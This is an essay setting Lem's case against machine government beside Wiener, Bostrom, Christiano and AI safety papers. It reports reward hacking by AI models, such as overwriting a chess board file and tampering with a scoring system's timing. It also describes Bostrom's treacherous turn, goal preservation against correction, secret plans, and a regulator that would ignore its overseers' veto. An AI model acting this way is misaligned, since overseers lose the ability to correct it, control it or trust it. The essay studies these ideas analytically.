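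Later users of Dubarle's phrase took up this fear. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre, Louis Kalfon, a senior French official, warned in *Le Monde* in 1980 about automated files on the population and the links between them. The people who ran those files were the ones who could abuse them.

Wiener, though, argued that the machine was too crude to take over. He wrote that it could not "yet" deal with the range of human possibilities, so his reassurance would hold only until machines improved enough to do so. His other worry, which better machines would make worse, was that people might transfer to the machine their responsibility for choosing between good and evil. Whoever does this, he wrote, will find the responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind". Lem gives a very similar warning in the *Summa*, where he discusses government by machine.

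### Lem's case against electrocracy

Lem arrives at his ruling machine in small steps. A company installs a black box to run a steel mill. The box may harm the workers, so the state adds labor laws to the box's initial program, which Lem calls the "axiomatic kernel". The box may then do more harm to somebody else, such as competitors or foreign steel producers, so it seems sensible to install a higher box to supervise all the company boxes. At first this higher box rules only over machines. Each new step is a reasonable response to a problem with the previous one, and nobody ever has to decide that machines should govern people.

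The higher box learns from its mistakes, and Lem expects it to make some terrible ones. It might lead the country through a series of crises before it becomes competent. It might also report that its instructions conflict, for instance that it can't both automate production and reduce unemployment unless the state retrains the workers who lose their jobs. Even if it came to know more than all the economists of the capitalist world together, it would still act on partial knowledge. Lem's main example is a regulator that ends up lowering the birth rate by a method that neither people nor the regulator itself recognizes, though he insists that such a device would be no "electronic Satan".

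He then gives several reasons why a society shouldn't let a machine rule it. The first, a political one, is that no regulator can suspend the laws of the system it regulates. A capitalist economy tends to swing between boom and slump, and if private ownership can't be changed, a regulator may be able to stop the swings only by force. Lem compares the resulting stability to that of a collapsing building held together with iron clamps, and he thinks tyranny and fascism arose this way. He also enjoys imagining how the owners of the self-regulating steel mill would react if its electronic brain decided to nationalize it.

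Another reason is secrecy. A regulator works best when each part of the system receives only the information it needs. This works for the parts of a machine or a body, but people want to know what is happening to their society as a whole. Lem concludes that a regulator connected to society would tend toward "cryptocracy", or rule in secret. Dubarle had already listed the ignorance of the masses as one of his two conditions for stable government by machine, but he described a skilled player exploiting that ignorance. Lem thinks secrecy could result from the regulator's ordinary operation, even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

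Lem's best argument is that societies change what they want. One generation may prefer to explore space, and another to redesign the human body. A well-designed regulator can therefore come into conflict with the people it governs, even if it shared their goals at the start and has done exactly what they originally asked. Lem writes that a society can't escape the burden of deciding its own fate by giving up that freedom to a regulator.

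Lem explains why the goals would diverge, but he doesn't say why people couldn't give the regulator new ones. Bostrom supplies a reason. He argues that an agent has an incentive to prevent changes to its goal, because it will usually achieve less of its present goal if someone changes it. If the regulator were an agent of this kind, an aim that suited society in one decade could bind it in all later ones. Lem was not thinking of such an agent, so it would be anachronistic to credit him with this conclusion.

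A defender of the machine could reply that human governments also keep secrets, act on partial knowledge and cling to outdated aims. Lem partly concedes this, saying that human managers often don't know the remote consequences of their decisions either. But people can question a minister about a policy before it takes effect, and the minister can at least try to answer. Lem's black box can't answer at every stage, because nobody knows its inner states. His case is therefore stronger against an opaque regulator than against one that could explain its reasoning honestly.

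Lem concludes that government by machine is "possible yet undesirable". He accepts using such machines for particular economic and administrative tasks, and as models for studying how societies work, provided that decisions and plans of action "always remain in human hands". Wiener had drawn much the same moral about responsibility ten years earlier, and Lem had very likely read him, so the warning as a whole probably has a source in common with the Western arguments. The argument about changing goals seems to be Lem's own addition, though it may come from the Soviet authors he read.

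### Losing power without a ruling machine

Christiano later described a future closer to Lem's than to Bostrom's. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he thinks people may use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, while losing the things they really care about. Institutions would become too complicated for people to steer, and human reasoning would gradually count for less, without any machine having to rebel. He says failure probably won't look like the standard picture, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

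In the second half of the essay, he adds that training might also produce systems that seek influence but behave well while they are weak. A war or some other shock might then cause many of them to fail at once, after which people could not regain control. This would be a kind of seizure of power, though without the single dominant machine in Bostrom's scenario.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose control as institutions stop needing them. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, institutions can do well while neglecting them, somewhat as a government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its citizens. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions would have less reason to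 respond. These losses of influence could also reinforce each other, because economic power influences politics and culture, which then change the rules of the economy.

Lem makes the same general claim, that people could lose control of their society through a series of sensible delegations and without any revolt, but he argues for it differently. In his story, people deliberately install a single regulator, which keeps trying to raise their standard of living. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the harm comes from competition between companies and between states, each of which would fall behind if it kept people in jobs that AI does better. This requires no central machine. Lem dismissed the idea of replacing people throughout civilization because nobody intended to do it, whereas on the newer theory it could happen without anyone intending it.

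Lem's remedy looks inadequate against this kind of loss. He allows machines to handle individual economic and administrative tasks, and even imagines "cybernetic rulers" with limited but extensive powers over particular areas. But he gives no way to tell when such tasks together amount to government. Every office in a country could follow his rule, and people could still end up approving decisions they no longer understood.

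The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that this kind of failure is implausible if developers can easily make each AI do what its user intends. People would then have extremely capable advisers, who could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organize against it. The objection is serious because gradual losses of power usually happen when people don't notice them or can't coordinate, and good advisers would help with both. But an adviser can't create bargaining power. It might correctly tell a worker that his company no longer needs him and that every competitor is also replacing workers like him.

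Another objection is that people don't need to work to have influence. Retired people produce very little, yet they vote, own much of the wealth in rich countries and generally get their pensions. If people owned the AI systems, they could live on the income and keep giving orders. That might work for those who own something, at least for a while. But ownership depends on courts and police, and pensioners today can rely on these partly because humans staff them.

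## Did Lem see that a machine's goals could be wrongly specified?

Lem knew that a machine can harm people without ruling them, by doing what they told it to do. His main example is a steel mill that regulates itself so well that it ruins its competitors. He acknowledged that the general warning was Wiener's.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

In his 1960 article, Wiener imagines an owner who wants a profitable business but programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity. Unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

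Wiener thought the same mistake could happen with weapons. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so programmers would have to use a war game. If the game's definition of victory differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival.

In these examples, people have described their purpose incompletely, and the machine acts so quickly or irrevocably that they can't intervene before it finishes. Wiener says that people in that situation had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The second condition is easy to overlook, but an owner who counted the bottles in his warehouse every week could stop the machine before a badly chosen goal ruined him.

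Wiener argues in *God and Golem, Inc.* that people usually reach their goals by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. If that feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, they lose the chance to turn back. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over if it headed for a tree.

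He also retells some old stories. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy orders a broom to fetch water, forgets the words that stop it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple acquire a talisman that grants wishes, and ask for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that their son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. They wish him back, hear a knock at the door, and use the last wish to make the ghost go away.

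The apprentice's order had no stopping point, whereas the couple received the exact sum they asked for but hadn't ruled out a terrible way of getting it. A third story, from the *Arabian Nights*, fits Wiener's point badly. A jinni decides to kill the fisherman who frees him from a jar, and the fisherman survives by flattering him into climbing back in. Because the jinni intends the harm and hasn't misunderstood an order, the story is closer to the revolt that Lem dismissed.

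Wiener explains the other two by saying that magic is literal-minded: it grants what people ask for, even when they should have asked for something else. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he had applied the term "literal-minded" to decision-making machines that could not learn. By 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. This seems right, because learning improves a machine's methods without necessarily correcting its goal. Samuel's checkers program learned which positions led to wins, but it could not have learned from its experience that its opponent was a child who needed some encouragement.

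Wiener adds that vague ideas about human purposes used to do little damage because people lacked the technical means to act on them thoroughly. More capable machines remove that limit, so they make the same badly chosen goal more dangerous. A lot of later work on AI safety starts from this premise too.

The chapter of *Cybernetics* that Lem cites is almost certainly "On Learning and Self-Reproducing Machines", which also tells these stories and draws the same moral. Lem therefore had access to the argument when he wrote about the steel mill.

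### A steel mill that does its job too well

Stafford Beer wanted the mill's "brain" to keep production steady despite shortages of ore, coal or labor, changes in demand, and breakdowns in the plant. Whenever something pushed the mill out of balance, it would reorganize itself until the balance returned, much as Ashby's Homeostat did to steady its needles. According to Lem, some experts complained that this imitation of an organism lacked "religion".

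Lem takes their complaint seriously. A natural organism has only one criterion of value, survival, and it may survive by destroying other organisms. Biologists don't call a hungry predator evil, but Lem asks whether a steel mill has the right to "devour" its competitors.

Lem asks several other questions that we can't answer by appealing to survival. Should the mill maximize production or profit? If new technology makes steel unnecessary, should the mill's tendency to survive turn it into a producer of plastic, and if so, why plastic rather than something else?

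Beer answered that a board of private owners would sit above the brain and make the most general decisions. Lem thinks this only appears to remove morality from the machine, because the brain still makes moral decisions whenever it lays off workers or cuts their pay to keep the mill running at its best. If it needs a manager's approval for every such step, it no longer regulates itself, but without that requirement it will affect people's lives in ways its builders never fully imagined. Lem thinks a single regulator could bring down a country's economy by "performing its set task too well" and bankrupting all its competitors.

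The economic collapse is an exaggeration. If one mill drives the others out of business, steelworkers lose their jobs and the survivor can raise its prices, but the country still has steel. To get a collapse, Lem would need such regulators in many industries, or some further step that he leaves out. Ruthless human owners had long been bankrupting their competitors without bringing down whole economies.

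The mill also differs from Wiener's stories in who suffers. The couple with the monkey's paw and the owner of the bottle factory are harmed by their own wishes, but the owners of Lem's mill might be delighted to see their competitors go bankrupt. For them, the goal could be exactly right. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever the reward function it acts on differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. By this definition, whether the mill is misaligned depends on whether the competitors and their employees are relevant. Lem clearly thinks they are, so his example combines two problems. The builders may have described their own wishes badly, or they may have described them well and left everyone else out.

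Lem sees that ignoring people's interests is profitable. A regulator that responds only to the prices of coal, ore, labor and steel will produce more efficiently than one that also takes into account the interests of workers and competitors, so an owner who installs the second kind may lose to one who installs the first. Lem thinks the first kind also can't be relied on to report the damage, because it doesn't really "know" when it is causing harm or to whom. He brings in Wiener at this point.

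### What happens when someone adds a rule

Lem warns that the obvious remedy, writing labor law into the mill's axiomatic kernel, may protect the workers but harm rival producers. He doesn't explain why, but a small example with invented numbers shows how it could happen.

| Plan | Output | Harm to workers | Harm to rivals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
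| 3 | 115 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A regulator that maximizes output picks plan 2. If the state forbids all harm to workers, the regulator picks plan 3 instead, since 115 is more than 100. The workers are now safe, but total harm has risen from 50 to 60. The rivals suffer because the kernel doesn't mention them, not because the regulator is hostile to them.

A penalty can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the regulator subtracts p from its score for every unit of harm to workers. Plan 2 then scores 120 − 40p, while plan 3 still scores 115, so any penalty above 0.125 makes the regulator switch to plan 3. If the penalty covers harm to rivals as well, the three plans score 100 − 10p, 120 − 50p and 115 − 60p. The regulator then never picks plan 3, and it picks plan 1 once p is above 0.5.

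Labor laws can still be useful. If plan 3 didn't exist, the ban would cut total harm from 50 to 10. Rules with gaps therefore do more damage when the regulator is good at finding plans, because it is more likely to find one like plan 3. The example also assumes that a unit of harm to a worker can be added to a unit of harm to a rival company. Many people would reject this, because losing customers to a cheaper producer is a normal part of business and losing an arm in a rolling mill isn't.

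Human managers respond to incomplete rules too, for instance by moving a factory to a country with weaker labor laws. Lem adds a regulator that might search for such responses far more thoroughly than they do.

### A theorem about what the goal leaves out

Lem says displaced harm is possible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, a machine with an incomplete goal is bound to make things worse.

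In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, such as output, wages and clean air. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can increase one only by reducing another. People give the machine a goal that includes only some of these attributes. The machine then keeps raising its score on that goal until it gets as close as it can to the maximum, or forever if there is no maximum. Each attribute has a minimum value.

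If this process settles, every attribute that the goal leaves out ends up at its floor. Suppose the goal leaves out clean air, and clean air is still above its floor. The machine could raise its score by reducing clean air a little and using the freed resources to produce more of something the goal includes, so the process has not yet settled.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. But by the main theorem, for any level of overall welfare, however terrible, the machine will eventually push welfare down to that level or below it if the floor of even one unmentioned attribute is low enough. For this to hold for every incomplete goal of this kind, the achievable states at least as good as any given level must form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or very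 bad. This tends to be true when returns diminish, so that the hundredth improvement in output is worth less than the first, while further losses of clean air continue to do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best achievable result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximize only the sum of the first two, it raises each to about 7.1 and lets the others drop to zero, for a total of about 14. (The loss here is limited because pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. Strictly speaking, the example therefore breaks one of the theorem's own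 assumptions.)

Lem's steel mill doesn't fit the theorem perfectly either. A rival company can go bankrupt only once, so the harm to it is limited. The theorem also concerns goals that a machine can always pursue further, whereas a homeostat is supposed to bring its variables within limits and then stop adjusting them. Lem blurs this difference by describing Beer's mill as both optimizing production and restoring equilibrium. But a machine built only to maintain equilibrium can still do a lot of damage. A competitor who undercuts such a mill's prices disturbs its equilibrium, and bankrupting him removes the disturbance permanently.

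Lem gives stranger examples when he turns to a regulator of the whole economy, which treats a high standard of living as its equilibrium. After a hundred years, he says, maintaining that standard might turn out to have given every sixth child a short tail, or to have caused a general decline in intelligence, because intelligent people are harder to regulate. No set of axioms could have covered all such outcomes in advance. Only the decline in intelligence resembles the theorem, because it makes the regulator's job easier, while the tails are an accident.

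Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. One is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. In the steel example, the regulator couldn't raise the harm to rivals above 10, and with the ban on harming workers it would have to choose plan 1. But someone has to tell the machine what to leave unchanged, and the problem arose because nobody could list everything that matters.

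The other remedy is for people to keep revising the goal. At each step they tell the machine to work on the attributes that currently yield the most welfare for the resources they use. This guarantees some improvement, at least until the most valuable attributes become equally valuable, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. If the machine might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. This remedy is essentially a mathematical version of Wiener's advice to keep people in the feedback loop, and it fails if the machine can stop them from changing its goal.

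### Bostrom's machine understands the order

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined the goal. In one of his examples, which Kozera retells, people ask a machine to make them smile, and it paralyzes their facial muscles in a permanent smile. If they forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it would stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask to be happy instead, it might put electrodes in their pleasure centers.

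The labor law in Lem's axiomatic kernel fails in much the same way. A rule blocks one harmful method, and the machine takes the best method that remains. Lem noticed that adding a condition can therefore move the harm somewhere else. Wiener doesn't make this point in his discussion of war games. He says that the machine will ignore the survival of its own side unless the definition of victory includes it, which sounds as if adding the missing condition would solve the problem.

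Lem probably anticipated Bostrom on this narrow point. He makes the same claim and sketches recognizably the same argument. He doesn't seem to have taken it from Wiener, though a Soviet source is possible. But Lem gives the point about labor law only one sentence, and the broader idea that a machine can do harm by achieving its stated goal comes from Wiener.

Bostrom's other examples go well beyond the steel mill. A machine given the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing equipment, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. Another machine studies human psychology by creating trillions of conscious simulated minds and deletes them afterward. Its builders may never have thought to protect such minds, because none existed when they wrote the goal.

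A deeper difference is that Lem's regulator doesn't know it is doing harm, which suggests that more knowledge might help. Bostrom says that his machine may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant and still do harm, because its goal is what they wrote down rather than what they had in mind.

Experiments in 2025 made this distinction less hypothetical. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told AI models to win against a strong chess program. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, often tried to tamper with the game, for example by overwriting the file that recorded the position of the pieces. Wiener had expected a game-playing machine to pursue only victory according to the rules, but these models had general access to a computer, so they could get around the rules of chess.

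METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, reported similar behavior in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the system's timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behavior followed the user's intentions, and its answer was no each time.

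This looks more like Bostrom's machine than Lem's, since o3 could apparently tell that the user didn't want what it was doing. But a model's answer afterward is weak evidence of what guided it during the task. Such cheating was also more than forty times as common on one set of tasks as on another, perhaps because the models could see exactly how METR would score the first set. Nobody was hurt, and the results show that capable models sometimes exploit a flawed score, which is much less than Bostrom's scenarios require.

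Bostrom calls the attempt to give a machine an explicit goal or set of rules "direct specification". According to Kozera, Bostrom thinks it is practically impossible to write rules for such a wide range of situations without an error when there is only one chance. Lem says that programming the regulator "amounts to legislation", but a parliament can usually amend a bad law, and a judge can ask what the law was for. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* draws a similar comparison with contracts, which never cover every case. Courts and shared customs fill many of the gaps in a contract between people, but a machine that maximizes a score gets no such help unless someone builds it in.

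### Are moral axioms only conventions?

The difficulty so far has been putting people's values into a machine. Lem begins his discussion of the steel mill with a more basic doubt, about whether any values are the right ones. He says morality is "arbitrary just as mathematics is", because in both cases people draw conclusions from axioms they have agreed to accept. People who reject Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, for example, get a different geometry from the ordinary one.

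In the same way, Lem says, a society could adopt the axiom that it must kill children born with disabilities. He calls this "Tarpeian" morality, after the rock from which the Romans threw condemned people. Lem rejects it, but he thinks people who condemn it are judging one moral system by the standards of another. He also points out that Babylonian temple prostitutes acted fully in line with their religion, while his own society condemned prostitution.

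This isn't a very good argument. Societies have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth, and some of them were wrong. Lem says that moral systems came from social evolution, not revelation, but arithmetic also developed over many centuries and isn't a matter of taste. His comparison with geometry has a weakness too, because physicists can measure which geometry describes the space we live in, even though mathematicians may study any they like. Lem would have to show that ethics has no equivalent of that measurement, and he doesn't try to.

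He doesn't stick to this position either. Later in the chapter, he says most of the regulatory systems people have lived under were too restrictive. He calls opposition to them "entirely rational" and says it reflects "objective evaluative criteria", not just the preferences of one culture. Perhaps he means that some rules serve human needs better than others, although a society is free to choose its ultimate aims. This would fit his remark that a model of society can be optimal only relative to freely chosen parameters.

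Even if moral axioms are conventions, people can in one sense still specify a machine's values correctly. The couple with the monkey's paw wanted their son to live, and that fact about them made their wish a mistake. We don't need a theory of moral truth to say so. Wiener's warning would therefore hold even if Lem were completely right about ethics.

The mill's owners, its workers and its foreign competitors want different things from it. If there are no moral facts beyond what people have agreed to, nothing outside their negotiations determines which axiomatic kernel is correct. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* also treats combining several people's preferences as an alignment problem. On Lem's view, it would be a political problem, because better engineering could carry out their decision but not make it for them.

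Bostrom prefers an approach he calls indirect normativity, in which the programmers describe a process for finding the right values instead of writing the values down. They might tell the machine to do what people would want if people had thought long and hard about it. Another version tells the machine to work out what is morally right and then do it. Kozera says Bostrom favors handing the question to a superintelligence because it would be better able to answer it than we are.

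If Lem is right, the version about moral truth gives the machine nothing to discover. The version about reflection could still work, because it depends only on what people would want. But people who start from different moral axioms might never agree, however long they think, just as the two kinds of geometry don't merge when mathematicians prove more theorems. The result would then depend on whose reflections the programmers include and how the machine combines them, and those choices look a lot like direct specification again.

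Kozera raises a different doubt, that nobody can be confident how a superintelligence would carry out such a task. A machine that follows orders literally could also misinterpret an order to do what people would want after long reflection. Bostrom's approach has one advantage because nobody has to list everything that matters in advance. That leaves a few chances to make a mistake instead of many, but those mistakes could be just as serious.

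Lem agrees that a fixed list of goals won't work, because each generation wants something different, but he concludes that people should keep choosing the goals themselves. They can do this only if they can still overrule the machine when they change their minds.

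## Could people still stop or correct the machine?

Lem gives his economic regulator a board of human advisers who can veto its plans, and a duty to publish those plans in advance. He then tells a story in which the regulator accepts every veto and publishes all the information it has, but still lowers the birth rate.

### The water supply and the tooth medicine

After many swings, the regulator has brought the economy into balance. Its forecasting section then detects a threat. The population is growing faster than the economy's ability to meet people's needs, so the standard of living will start to fall, perhaps next year or in thirty years.

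The regulator also receives information about a chemical that doesn't harm health but slows ovulation. A woman who takes it regularly can conceive on only a few days a year instead of more than a hundred. The regulator decides to put tiny doses in the whole country's drinking water. The plan has to stay secret, because many people would otherwise drink from rivers and wells.

Lem then introduces the safeguards. The regulator's program now requires it to announce every change it intends to make, and the advisers can stop it with a "safety brake". The advisers find out about the water and stop the plan, so the safeguards work on this occasion.

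But the population is still growing, so the regulator looks for other methods. It might get people to marry later or make small families profitable. If that isn't enough, it tries a less direct method.

Lem imagines a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutated gene lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutated gene, which comes from an older medicine against baldness. The regulator detects that population growth falls where people use the tooth medicine and reports this to the advisers. They test the medicine on animals that have never taken the baldness medicine, so they find no effect on fertility and let the regulator promote it.

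An example with invented numbers shows why the test fails. Suppose 40 percent of people carry the baldness gene and 5 percent carry the tooth gene. If the two are independent, 2 percent carry both. Once the regulator has spread the tooth gene to 50 percent of people, 20 percent carry both. None of the laboratory animals carry both, however much of the tooth medicine they get. Lem makes the genes recessive, so the real calculation would be more complicated.

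Lem admits that the example is primitive, and the advisers seem rather careless. The regulator found the correlation in records about people, so the advisers could have studied the same records and might have noticed that the effect appeared only in families that had also used the baldness medicine. But Lem expects a real regulator to work through much longer chains of causes. A country with 1,000 medicines has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so nobody could test every combination. Lem also mentions thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for several years before recognizing that it caused severe birth defects.

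### Why the advisers fail

Lem claims that in most cases the advisers won't know whether to use the brake. Anyone who read the plan for the water supply could see what was wrong with it, but the announcement about the tooth medicine is true and sounds harmless. Lem doesn't show that most decisions are like this one, but a regulator of a whole economy would make so many that even a small share of hidden harms could be serious.

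He also claims that the advisers can't solve the problem by using the brake whenever they are unsure. If they use it too often, regulation becomes "rather illusory" and society falls into chaos. The first claim is plausible, since a regulator that can't carry out its plans isn't regulating anything. The second also assumes that society has come to depend on the regulator too heavily to manage without it.

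Lem also wonders whose interests the advisers would represent. In his comparison, President Kennedy represents the box, which proposes free health care and a pension system, and Congress applies the brake. The pension part of the example is inaccurate, because the United States had had public pensions since the 1930s. Even a brake that works perfectly can block changes that would benefit most people.

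Advisers with a veto can judge most plans correctly and still approve mostly objectionable ones, if most of the plans they review are objectionable. Suppose the regulator considers 1,000 ways of lowering the birth rate, and people would object to 990 of them if they understood them fully. If the advisers judge 90 percent of the plans of each kind correctly, they approve 99 objectionable plans and 9 acceptable ones, so about 92 percent of the plans they approve are objectionable. If only half of the 1,000 plans were objectionable, the figure would be 10 percent.

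The advisers are equally good in both cases, so the outcome depends on how often the regulator's aim leads it to plans that people wouldn't want. Lem's advisers can veto a method, but in his story they never tell the regulator to stop lowering the birth rate or to look for ways of feeding more people. They can stop the machine but don't correct it, and after each veto it searches for a method they are less likely to recognize.

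Finally, Lem claims that the machine conceals nothing. It fails to warn anyone about the genes because it "will not know itself what exactly it is doing". It searches for correlations among millions of social facts and uses the ones that help keep the economy in balance, without knowing that genes exist. Forcing it to be honest would therefore not help, because it has already told the advisers everything it knows.

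This is true of the tooth medicine but not of the water supply. The regulator predicts that people will avoid the water if they find out, so it has to choose between telling them and keeping the economy in balance. A machine that can make this prediction already has a reason to deceive people. Only the rule about publishing prevents the deception, and Lem doesn't consider whether the regulator might look for a way around that rule.

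### Too fast to stop, or too slow to notice

Lem probably owes the point about the advisers' judgment to Wiener. In the chapter of *Cybernetics* that Lem almost certainly had in mind, Wiener says he has often heard that learning machines can't be dangerous because people can turn them off. He replies that people can do this effectively only if they know whether the danger point has come, and building the machine doesn't guarantee that they will know. He also repeats his warning that machines may act faster than people can understand them.

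In his 1960 article, Wiener compares this to driving. By the time a driver has seen a wall and reacted, the car may already have hit it. He adds that similar problems arise when the process is much slower than the person. His example is science, in which fifty years are like a day in someone's life, so a scientist can see only a small part of the process.

Lem's regulator is dangerous partly because its effects are slow. The advisers have time to think about the tooth medicine, but they could all be dead before the birth rate falls far enough for anyone to investigate. If a machine is too fast, people can try to slow it down or make it wait for permission. Neither would help with the regulator, because it already waits for permission and the harm takes generations to appear.

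In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener is equally sceptical about automatic safeguards. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding if it breaks. This is useful when they know what kind of failure to expect, but it has very little value against a danger nobody has recognized, and Wiener warns that such dangers "do not bear a label on their face". Lem's safety brake has the same weakness. The two books came out in the same year, so neither man is likely to have taken the point from the other, but both were developing an argument Wiener had already published.

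Wiener's operators miss their chance to intervene, whereas Lem's use their veto several times and end up with a plan whose harm is harder to see. Wiener's chapter doesn't describe repeated vetoes, so the idea may be Lem's own, though he could have found it in his Soviet reading.

### A machine that waits until it is strong

Good's condition was that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo points out that people who quote his prediction often leave this condition out. Obedience alone doesn't meet the condition, because the machine has to know what the dangers are before it can tell anyone how to avoid them. Lem's regulator is about as docile as a machine can be. It reports its plans and stops when the advisers tell it to, but it can't advise anyone about genes it knows nothing about.

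Wiener doubted that a machine could be both intelligent and docile. He compared it to a slave, whose owner wants him to be clever enough to help but also completely subservient. He thought many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have dominated their masters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a slave has interests of his own that his owner violates, whereas a machine might have no aims except those its builders gave it. Good had relied on a similar idea in his 1959 lecture, writing that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

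Finding out whether a machine really has that aim is difficult. The machine in Bostrom's takeover scenario cooperates while it is weak, so that people don't switch it off or change its goal, and stops cooperating once they can no longer prevent it from pursuing that goal. He calls this a "treacherous turn". The machine might even behave better as it becomes more intelligent, because it can better work out what its testers hope to see.

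A long record of good behavior is then very weak evidence that the machine is safe. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same online reading group that discussed decisive advantages, explains that Bostrom turns to other methods of control because developers can't rely on watching what a machine does.

These methods fall into two classes. Capability control limits what a machine can do. Developers can confine it so that it affects the world only through narrow channels, arrange its situation so that cooperating serves its goals, restrict its abilities or information, or install tripwires that detect signs of trouble and react automatically. Motivation selection tries to shape the machine's goals. Besides direct specification and indirect normativity, it includes giving the machine very modest ambitions, or starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent.

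A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) stresses that developers have to use these methods before a machine becomes superintelligent. Afterward, it might have a decisive strategic advantage, and people might be unable to restrict it at all. Lem's advisers face no such deadline because the regulator never tries to take control from them, so they could install a better brake even after it had run for fifty years.

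The safety brake is most like a tripwire, and the duty to publish is a simple case of direct specification. Both are weak against a harm that nobody has thought of. Limiting the machine's information might make Bostrom's machine safer, but it would make Lem's regulator worse. If the regulator knew some genetics, it might at least warn the advisers about the two medicines.

| Machine | Why people fail to stop it | Would more time help? | Would honest reports help? |
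|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's fast machine | It finishes before they understand what it is doing | Yes | Only if they could read them in time |
| Lem's regulator | Nobody, including the machine, knows about the harm | Only if someone studied the right records | No, its reports are already honest |
| Bostrom's deceptive machine | It hides its aims until it can resist them | Not if it uses the time to grow stronger | Yes, but it has a reason not to give them |

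Lem's and Bostrom's stories are only partly alike. In both, people approve of a machine that later harms them. But Bostrom's machine has to understand its overseers well enough to fool them, whereas Lem's passes their oversight without any theory of what they want. Lem's kind of failure requires a less capable machine, and ordinary statistical software could probably cause it on a small scale. Bostrom's would be much harder to recover from, because the machine would resist every attempt to correct it.

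### The off-switch game

Lem assumes that the regulator will stop when the advisers tell it to. Bostrom's theory of instrumental convergence gives a reason to doubt this, since a machine can't achieve its goal once someone turns it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examine when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. They quote a 1951 radio talk in which Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and ask how hard that would be.

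In their model, a robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan immediately, which includes disabling the off switch. It can propose the plan and wait while a human either allows it or turns the robot off. Or it can turn itself off. The plan is worth some amount U to the human, which may be negative, and turning the robot off is worth zero. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U.

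Suppose first that the human always decides correctly. If the robot waits, the human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot never gets a bad result. Waiting is then at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The robot accepts the human's decision because it contains information about U, which the robot is trying to maximize, so it doesn't need a separate rule to obey.

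Suppose Lem's regulator has a plan that is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it asks a board that never makes mistakes, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.7.

A real board makes mistakes. If it misjudges good and bad plans at the same rate e, the value of asking is 0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e = 0.7 − e. The regulator gains by asking only if e is below 0.3. If each question also takes up board time worth, say, 0.1, the limit falls to 0.2.

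More generally, suppose the regulator assigns a plan a probability p of being good, where p is at least one half, and the board errs with probability e. Asking the board is worth p − e, and acting without asking is worth 2p − 1. Asking is therefore better only when e is below 1 − p, the probability the regulator assigns to the plan being bad.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting unasked | Value of asking a perfect board | Error rate at which asking stops being better |
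|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A more confident regulator therefore needs a better board before it will defer to it, and one that was certain of its plan would ignore any board that might veto it by mistake. Ignoring the board is reasonable if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident regulator might see its advisers in the same way, even though it would have the most errors for them to correct.

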